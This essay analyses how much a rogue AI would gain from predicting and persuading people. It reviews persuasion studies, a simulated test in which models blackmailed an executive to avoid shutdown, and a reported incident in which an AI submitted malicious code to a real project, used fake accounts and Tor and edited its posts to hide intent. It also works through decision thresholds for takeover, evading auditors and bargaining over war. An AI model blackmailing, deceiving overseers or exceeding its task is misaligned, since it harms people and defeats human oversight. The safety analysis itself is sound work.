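*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open AI persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21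 percentage points.

One likely reason is that a covert persuader has to wait for its subject to come up and can't argue insistently without revealing its intent. This hinders an AI that hopes to shift public opinion slowly and secretly more than one that wants the technician to wait an hour, since the second AI can ask openly and hide only its motive.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuaders, their influence should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of it. The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, because successful covert influence would be hard to detect. But few people will argue with a machine for 14 minutes unless they are paid, and that alone may explain why no influence is visible.

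### What personal data add to persuasion

If detailed knowledge of people makes an AI much more influential, a message written for one person should work much better than a good message written for everybody. Experiments on personalisation test this more directly than any of the research on digital twins.

The best-known positive result comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who in 2025 had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent. Its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. But this compares an AI with personal data to a human without it, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the data. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*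 (2025) describes a cleaner comparison, in which AI-written political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality, though the effect on each person was small.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. An AI that misjudges the technician could therefore be less persuasive than if it had used a generic appeal.

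In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the user made it more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with the gains from using a larger model or training it further. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reviews two smaller sets of experiments, with GPT-3 and GPT-4, in which tailored messages were also only a little more persuasive than a well-written general one.

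Personal data of this sort seem to help a little, but less reliably than a good supply of facts. That fits the evidence from digital twins, which suggests that demographics and general questionnaires reveal little about how one person's response will differ from another's. But there hasn't been much research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. The experiments also mostly used only a few facts about each person and covered political subjects, on which the same arguments may appeal to many people. None of them tested whether a model could use three years of someone's e-mail to obtain a favour from that person.

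Personal data might be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about signing a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, and exploratory analysis suggested that most of the effect was on people who already supported the cause. An AI that could tell which of forty employees already thought the shutdown was a mistake might gain more from knowing this than from any choice of words.

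The choice of strategy made less difference. The researchers tried eight, which raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The best let the model choose and combine techniques during the conversation, but it beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty for an AI trying to change behaviour may be getting people to engage with it at all.

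### Blackmail in a simulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rogue AI could also use threats. Personal data may be essential for these, because an AI can't blackmail people without knowing something they want to hide.

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 leading models, from Anthropic and other companies, control of e-mail at a fictional company. The e-mails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down. Models from several companies threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead, and in one version of the test Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time.

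These models had to predict that the executive would rather keep the AI running than have his affair exposed. This required one private fact and some common knowledge about people, but no detailed model of this man. Nobody knows if the prediction was right, because the executive was fictional and the test ended with the threat. A real executive might have given in, or he might have told his wife and shut the AI down.

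Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the AI few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the high rate doesn't show how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary work.

### Pressure on a real software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI tried to pressure a real person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had told several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. The institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

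In the most serious case, Mythos 5 misidentified a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of the network it had to break into. It submitted malicious code to the project, but the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it. The model then created fake accounts and used them to assure the maintainer that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

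The model also used information about the people it was dealing with. The Record reports that the model looked up the developers' public profiles, and NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that it signed one message with a Danish name to seem more credible to a maintainer who spoke Danish.

Mythos 5's plan evidently relied on a prediction that the maintainer would give way if other people vouched for the code. The prediction was reasonable but wrong. When somebody challenged its code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, but it kept to the same plan.

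Feedback helps only an agent that learns from it, and Anthropic's later experiments suggest that Mythos 5 was bad at this. When Anthropic replayed the incident from a point before the attack, the model attacked in 83% of the replays. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives a range of 0% to 13% for three other models. When the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, its rate fell to 13%. Once an attack had begun, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic thinks the model's own progress notes convinced it that the plan was sound.

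The model was also often wrong about whether it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test and found that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

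The model had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The Tor traffic triggered an alert at the institute, and staff stopped all the tests within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had lasted about three days.

One maintainer's refusal doesn't show how often such pressure would fail. The institute thinks that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them.

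Neither this incident nor the blackmail test shows that predicting the person better would have changed the result. The executive couldn't respond, and a maintainer who reads code carefully might reject malicious code no matter who vouches for it. The two cases also don't show an AI pursuing its own long-term plan against people. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was trying throughout to complete the task it had received, and the blackmail took place in a story researchers had written.

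### From changed opinions to actions

Even if an AI convinces the technician that a delay would be sensible, she may still follow the shutdown procedure. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue, the approach that beat the debaters, was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of the eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

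People also give up very little when they sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus. A technician who ignored the shutdown procedure might lose her job, and no persuasion experiment has asked people to take a risk like that.

Changes of opinion also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments with voters, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The decline wouldn't matter to an AI that needed only an hour's delay, but one that needed supporters for years would have to keep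 persuading them and would risk discovery each time.

Most experiments also test people separately, whereas colleagues talk to each other. If an AI gives each of twelve employees a different reason for a delay, any of the 66 possible pairs might compare what they heard. Outsiders can also notice something wrong. During the July incident, a member of the public became suspicious of the malicious code and opened it in a secure environment for examining such code.

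People may resist if they know they are targets, but the evidence is mixed. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a timely warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people about AI gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. Belief still fell by about 9 points among those who were told.

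The people in that experiment knew the AI would argue with them, but they had no reason to think it meant them harm. A technician who knew an AI was trying to prevent its shutdown would have much more reason to distrust it. She could also follow a rule that doesn't depend on how good its arguments are, such as never delaying a shutdown at the request of the AI being shut down.

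## How accurate a prediction must be to change the outcome

If the technician never delays a shutdown at an AI's request, an AI that correctly predicts this still can't get her to delay one. The prediction helps only if the AI can ask someone else or drop the plan. How accurate a prediction must be therefore depends on what the AI can do with it and what the AI stands to gain or lose.

### The decision threshold

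Suppose an AI can either attempt something or leave things as they are. Let W be the value it places on winning, L the value of losing, S the value of not trying, and p the chance of success. The AI gains by acting if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > S.

Subtracting L from both sides gives p × (W − L) > S − L, so the AI should act only if

p > (S − L) / (W − L).

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat someone who may be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of being ill.

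A prediction changes the AI's decision only if it moves p, or the AI's belief about p, across the threshold. If an AI expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, it loses little by failing, so S is barely above L, and it might act on a 5% chance without knowing anything about the people involved. The threshold is near 100% for an AI that expects to get most of what it wants by waiting, and even excellent predictions may not be enough to make it act.

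*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that an AI gains by confronting people only if it cares enough about the future and would lose little enough by confronting them, relative to the risk that they will shut it down. People make confrontation more attractive to the AI if they prepare to shut it down first, and less attractive if they offer it something for cooperating, much as states do in the bargaining model of war.

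### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI needs one person to grant a request. Of the 10,000 people who could grant it, 5% would. The AI asks one person at a time. Anyone who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the request, which would expose the AI and end the attempt. Otherwise, the AI asks someone else.

Let c be the share of people who comply among those the AI asks. Each request succeeds with probability c and exposes the AI with probability 0.2 × (1 − c). If neither happens, the AI is back where it started, so only the relative size of these two probabilities matters. The chance of succeeding before exposure is

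c / (c + 0.2 × (1 − c)).

If the AI chooses people at random, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or about 21%.

Now suppose the AI can imperfectly predict who is most willing to comply. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) calculates how much such predictions help an employer choose among job applicants. It assumes that the test scores and the quality they are meant to predict both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r.

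Under the same assumption, the 5% who comply are those whose willingness is at least 1.645 standard deviations above average. For the 100 people with the highest predicted willingness, the top 1%, the predictions average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved on survey answers, these people's actual willingness averages only 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53, standard deviations above the mean, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98, within the group. Those who comply are at least (1.645 − 0.53) / 0.98, or about 1.1, of the group's standard deviations above its average, which is about 13% of the group. With r = 0.6, the group's average willingness is 1.60, almost at the cut-off, and about 48% comply.

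| Whom the AI asks | Share who comply | Success before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 5% | 21% |
| Top 5%, r = 0.2 | 11% | 38% |
| Top 1%, r = 0.2 | 13% | 43% |
| Top 5%, r = 0.6 | 31% | 69% |
| Top 1%, r = 0.6 | 48% | 82% |

If W = 1 and L = 0, the threshold is S. With S = 0.4, an AI that chose people at random would not try, but one that used the weak predictor and asked only people in the top 1% would. With S = 0.6, the AI would try with the strong predictor but not the weak one. With S = 0.1, it would try without any predictor, though prediction would still make success much more likely.

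Taylor and Russell pointed out that a test weakly correlated with performance is far more useful to an employer who can choose a few people from many applicants. If half of all applicants would do well, an employer who hires the top-scoring tenth on a test with a correlation of 0.5 will find that 84% of them do. A common measure of the time rated a test with that correlation as only 13% "efficient", and one with a correlation of 0.2 as 2%. Taylor and Russell were arguing against pessimism about weak correlations, which could just as easily arise about an AI's predictions of human behaviour.

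The benefit shrinks quickly when the AI can't be selective. If it had to ask half of the 10,000 people, a predictor with r = 0.6 would raise compliance only from 5% to 9%. If the request can go only to the technician, the AI can't choose whom to ask, but it can still estimate her chance of complying. If a predictor with r = 0.6 rated her willingness as average, that estimate would be 2%, lower than the 5% base rate.

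The bell curves are a strong assumption because the example depends on the most extreme people. A predictor that separates ordinary people well but makes mistakes about unusual ones could have the same correlation but pick a much worse top 1%. In the study of Facebook posts, language models did worst with people at the extremes. The correlation of 0.2 also comes from survey answers rather than responses to dangerous requests.

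The result also depends heavily on how likely a refusal is to expose the AI. If only 2% of refusals exposed it, the AI could choose at random and succeed 72% of the time. If every refusal exposed it, the AI would succeed only 48% of the time, even with the strong predictor. An organisation that raised the chance of a refusal being reported from 20% to 50% would cut the weak predictor's success rate from 43% to 23%, cancelling nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

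### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

Weak prediction is useful in this example because the AI needs to be right only once. But in many plans, every step has to work. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, succeeds only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the plan to pass a 60% threshold, each step must be about 95% likely to succeed.

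If the AI needs two people to comply before anyone exposes it, its chance of success is the square of the earlier figure, which is about 4% with random choices, 18% with the weak predictor and 68% with the strong one. If it needs ten people, its chance is about one in 5,000 with the weak predictor and 14% with the strong one.

AI agents doing ordinary work have a similar problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, an agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 2.6 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

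Ord now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success rates alone can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same pattern. Either way, long plans require more reliability than short ones unless the agent can notice a failed step and repeat it.

### Correlated errors

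These calculations treat each attempt or step as independent, but mistakes often have a common cause. A second try is much less useful if whatever made the first one fail is still there. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's tests, in which AI agents tried the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

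In the example, the strong predictor finds people of whom 48% comply on average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff have been warned about such requests. If they haven't, 96% of the chosen people comply, and if they have, nobody does. The AI's chance of success falls from 82% to 50%, because asking more people can't help once everyone has been warned. With a threshold of 0.6, it should no longer act.

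By contrast, shared causes make a plan more likely to succeed when every step must work. If the ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, all depend on a single fact, such as whether anyone is monitoring the network, they succeed or fail together. The whole plan then has a 90% chance, instead of the 35% it would have if the steps were independent. An AI whose errors are highly correlated would do better with long plans, and worse with repeated attempts, than we would expect from its average accuracy.

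### Acting only when confident

An AI doesn't have to act on every prediction. In selective prediction, which researchers have studied since at least 1970, a predictor answers only when it is confident enough. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to leave the predictor unchanged and accept only predictions above a set confidence level. Asking only the top 1% of people is one example. An AI could also wait for the right night or choose among several plans. Average accuracy can therefore understate the danger, but only if the AI tends to be more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones.

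*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict if a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of that reader's reactions to earlier comments. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, was right 54% of the time. A simple rule based on how often the reader had liked earlier comments was right 59% of the time.

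The model's confidence was almost useless for choosing which predictions to trust, averaging 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than a 3-billion-parameter one but worse calibrated.

Training on other readers' reactions largely solved the problem. Accuracy rose to 76%, and the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to less than one. Its confidence now averaged 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong. An AI with thousands of records of similar responses could probably learn which of its predictions to trust, but it would have no such records for an attempted takeover.

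A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* discusses two prostate cancer models, and the one that ranked patients better was poorly calibrated. Similarly, an AI might correctly identify the 100 people most willing to comply but not know whether 13% or 48% of them would, which it needs to know to decide whether to ask anyone.

### Overconfidence

The AI decides based on its estimate of p. Suppose it uses the weak predictor with S = 0.6 but estimates that 26% of the chosen people will comply, twice the true share. It then puts its chance of success at 64% and goes ahead, although the true chance is 43% and waiting would have been better by its own values. An overestimate of this size is plausible, since GPT-4 exaggerated treatment effects by about the same factor.

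*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports direct observations of this kind of mistake. The researchers offered language models nine coding contracts in sequence, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. Declining cost nothing, so the threshold was (0 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that correctly predicted which tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

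All the models overestimated their chances of success. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so the losses came from bad forecasts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of those offered. Its profits rose even though it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. In a separate experiment with longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

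These models are old by late 2026, but overconfidence has persisted. In *Blind Spots* (2026), newer models estimated their chance of completing a computer task before starting it, and they overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. This overconfidence may not last, since *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training an agent's stated confidence against the eventual results could make it a reliable early sign of success or failure. All three studies concern a model's own technical work, and models can be better calibrated about people. The ranges that Vivalt's models gave for the results of economics experiments were roughly calibrated.

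People would not necessarily be safer if a rogue AI were overconfident. The chance of success an AI needs before it acts depends on what it would lose by failing, and harm to people counts only if the AI cares about them. An attempt with a 5% chance of success might still destroy data or cut off a hospital's power before anyone stops it. A well-calibrated AI would make fewer hopeless attempts, but a larger share of its attempts would succeed.

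### Attitude to risk

W, L and S are values to the AI, not amounts of money or computing power. An AI that is risk-averse in resources values each additional unit less the more it already has. This brings the value of a modest, certain amount closer to the value of winning, which raises the threshold.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have this attitude. Anna Salamon had presented an earlier version of the idea, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which she credited mostly to Carl Shulman. Thornley and MacAskill illustrate their proposal with an AI for which w dollars have the value

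u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Suppose winning brings $100, losing brings nothing, and not trying leaves the AI with $40. An AI that is neutral about risk needs a 40% chance of success, so the weak predictor's 43% is enough. For the cautious AI, $40 is worth 0.33 and $100 is worth 0.63, so the threshold is 0.33 / 0.63, or 52%, and 43% is too low. The chance of ending up with nothing deters it. Being unsure whether the chance of success is 30% or 56% changes neither AI's decision, because an AI that maximises expected value treats this as 43%.

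Thornley and MacAskill want to use this caution to make deals. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If it is cautious, it would cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same odds would demand more than half the universe.

Better prediction of people would make such deals more expensive and could make them impossible. By the same formula, if success in the example brought practically unlimited resources, an AI choosing people at random would cooperate for about $53, and one with the weak predictor for about $180. An AI with the strong predictor, which gives it an 82% chance of success, would refuse any payment if it were only 51% confident of being paid, but would accept about $240 if it were 90% confident. Forethought accepts that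 the proposal fails for AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of success, and recommends it for the less powerful AIs that come before them.

An extremely risk-averse AI poses a different danger, because it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Accurate predictions might help such an AI most in securing small, nearly certain gains, for example by identifying the one clerk who never checks invoices.

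Training can produce some of the desired caution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then offering it astronomically large ones. Training raised the share of cases in which the model chose the safer option, labelled "cooperate", from about 2% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the method. Even with the best method, the model still gambled on taking over the world in about a third of cases, which is not much protection.

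In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues instead trained models on a written description of a cautious character. Two Gemma models became almost as cautious as models that could read the description while answering, but two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good bets whenever the choice was close.

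Without special training, recent models have moved towards neutrality about risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated this chance as worth about 7.6 guaranteed tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which is as close to the average payout of 10 as the researchers expected from a risk-neutral model. But four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At the highest stakes, Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15% of the average winnings for a guaranteed amount.

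These were hypothetical gambles with even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) is slightly more encouraging, since five of the six models it tested ranked in nearly the same order from most to least cautious on three different tasks.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would deprive people of warnings, because they would attempt a takeover only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that people could pay an AI to reveal its misalignment, which would warn them just as well and do no damage. In a discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal added that a takeover attempt probably has to get far before it convinces governments, and by then it has a real chance of succeeding.

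## Which catastrophic scenarios depend on predicting people

How much a rogue AI would gain from predicting people depends on how it would cause a catastrophe. An AI that needs a clerk to approve an invoice has to predict the clerk, but a catastrophe could involve hundreds of such approvals or none. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, list four advantages that AIs might have in a takeover: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Only politics and persuasion obviously require an understanding of people.

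### A covert seizure of power

Suppose an AI hides a back door in software that a government will install next year, and the plan fails if anyone finds it before then. The AI has to predict what engineers, auditors and security staff will notice over many months, and whether they will report it.

If 50 people could see traces of the plan, and each independently has a 5% chance of raising the alarm in time, the AI has about an 8% chance of staying hidden. If each has a 1% chance, it stays hidden 61% of the time. For the AI to have a 90% chance of staying hidden, each person's chance of raising the alarm has to be about 0.2%.

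An AI would need a lot of data to know that the chance of a report was so low. If it had seen 1,500 similar traces go unreported, it could be 95% confident that the true reporting rate was below 0.2%. If it had seen only 100, it could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 3%. Digital twins, whose answers correlated with people's at about 0.2 in the largest study, might help an AI find the less attentive auditors, but they couldn't establish that the rate was so low.

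The AI's chances are much better if the 50 people share a blind spot, such as a log that nobody reads. Finding one could help it more than 50 personal profiles would, and might require only the company's written procedures. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand how people test and monitor them better than researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test so that people monitor it less. That requires predicting an institution that follows rules, which may be easier than predicting the people who work there.

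The AI can seldom correct a mistake that gets it discovered. After a near miss it could change its plan, but only if it realised that somebody had become suspicious, and people who suspect an AI may stop writing about their suspicions where it can read them.

### Open conflict

In an open conflict, people know they have an opponent, and the AI has to predict what governments, armed forces and publics will do. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) analyses this case with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states sometimes fight even though fighting is wasteful.

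An AI and people dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI has a probability p of winning, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side. Both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the resources to war.

The AI would rather fight than accept its present share, q, if p(1 − d) is greater than q. This is the same decision threshold as before, with the present share as the value of not trying. Even then, a suitable deal would be better for the AI than fighting, provided that the two sides agree about p and trust each other to keep their word.

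If they disagree about p, there may be no suitable deal. Let a be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning and h the estimate that people make of the same chance. The AI will accept no less than a(1 − d), and people will accept no less than (1 − h)(1 − d). No deal can satisfy both if these demands add up to more than 1, which happens when

a − h > 1/(1 − d) − 1.

At d = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 70% and people put it at 40%. The AI then demands at least 0.56 and people demand at least 0.48. These total 1.04, so no deal is possible. If the AI's estimate were 60%, the demands would total 0.96 and a deal would be possible.

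Overconfidence on one side can be enough to rule out a deal, whereas two sides that each expect to lose can easily agree. The more destructive the war would be, the more the sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If war would destroy 5% of what they are fighting over, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 105%. If it would destroy half, a deal is possible however confident both sides are.

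Goldstein expects large disagreements, partly because an AI's strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war. Such a war might be mainly about control of computers and information, and the AI might make decisions far faster than people can follow. Biological weapons wouldn't work on an AI. Nobody can reliably read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and it may behave differently in war from how it behaved in tests.

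These difficulties alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree, because both might be uncertain in the same way. Goldstein gives further reasons to expect them to err in different directions. An AI may analyse the evidence quite differently from people. Each side has a motive to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody knows the AI's real strength. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. If people are certain of winning (h = 0), no deal is possible once the AI rates its own chances above 25%.

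### When only the AI can predict its opponent

Suppose that the AI predicts people well but people can't predict it. Its estimate of p becomes accurate, while theirs stays at 40%. With d = 0.2, this can prevent a war or cause one:

| True chance that the AI wins | AI's estimate without good foresight | Result | AI's estimate with good foresight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | No deal | 50% | A deal is possible |
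| 70% | 40% | A deal is possible | 70% | No deal |

In the top row, the AI expected people to surrender quickly but learns that they won't. In the bottom row, it discovers a weakness that neither side had noticed, and people won't offer it enough to keep the peace.

An AI could try to avoid a war with humans by explaining why it would win. But if its advantage came from knowing that a particular general would hesitate for two days, the explanation would let people replace the general. They might also think the AI was bluffing. An advantage in prediction is therefore hard to use in bargaining, because the AI may lose it by proving it exists.

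Foresight could also help the AI get more without fighting. If both sides think the AI has a 50% chance of winning a war, any share for the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both than fighting. An AI that knew exactly how much people would concede could hold out for nearly 60%.

Better prediction can't prevent every war. Suppose both sides know that the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and that whoever wins this year also controls the pot next year. The whole pot is worth 1 a year. Attacking now is worth 0.72 a year to people, or 1.44 over two years. If they wait, the AI might let them have the whole pot this year, but next year it could demand at least 0.72 and leave them 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28, so an accurate forecast of the AI's growth gives people a reason to attack now.

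Goldstein calls this a power shift and thinks it especially likely with AI, which may improve suddenly or help improve itself. Bargaining over an off switch has the same problem, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and can't count on getting the same terms later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

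Once a war has begun, each side also has to predict whether the other will hold back. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. An AI that had read human history could work out which limits people tend to recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. People have no similar history of AIs from which to work out which limits an AI would recognise. A war could therefore become total even if the AI predicted people perfectly, because it would foresee that they wouldn't trust it to hold back.

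A war may last from weeks to years, so an AI could correct some of its mistakes as it saw how people fought, but it couldn't undo the decision to start the war. Russia's misjudgement of Kyiv in 2022 shows that this decision can rest on a bad prediction. However, the experiments with strategic games suggest that an AI might predict average choices quite well once both sides know the rules.

All this assumes the two sides are roughly comparable in power. Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than people, since such AIs would have no reason to bargain with them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that if AI research starts to accelerate itself, the resulting AIs could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". An AI that strong could win even if it predicted human behaviour badly.

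### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and much of their power to influence these systems as consumers and strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to respond to what its citizens want.

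Competition is the main cause in this account. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, so its owners and managers may have little choice but to hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough to stop it. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs.

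AI-run firms could come to produce most of an economy's output without their AIs foreseeing that result or predicting any particular person. Suppose, for illustration, that these firms produce 10% of output and grow 10% a year faster than firms that people run. They would produce more than half after about 23 years. Their AIs would only have to be somewhat better or cheaper, on average, than the managers they replace.

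Prediction contributes to that advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be better than people at anticipating market trends, and a shop's AI has to know roughly what customers will buy. But these forecasts cover groups of people over days or months, and firms soon correct them using sales figures. If one firm's AI forecasts badly, a rival with a better one takes its customers, and human influence still declines.

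The argument depends on a much harder prediction, that people will notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, but no AI has to make this prediction for the process to continue. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this failure, including that companies made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They could be wrong, as people have often regulated profitable industries.

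Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes another catastrophe that no single person or AI plans, in which separate harms such as disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons make each other worse. Some of these harms involve predicting people. For example, AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their posts, and somebody could use those facts for blackmail. Bales explicitly assumes that no AI has unlimited ambitions. Withholding personal data from a potential rogue AI would do little to prevent either this catastrophe or the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

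### A technical route

A rogue AI might instead copy itself to computers nobody is watching, break into laboratories or factories, and build something that kills people or makes the planet uninhabitable. It would only have to predict the few people who could stop it early on, and perhaps only for a few hours or days.

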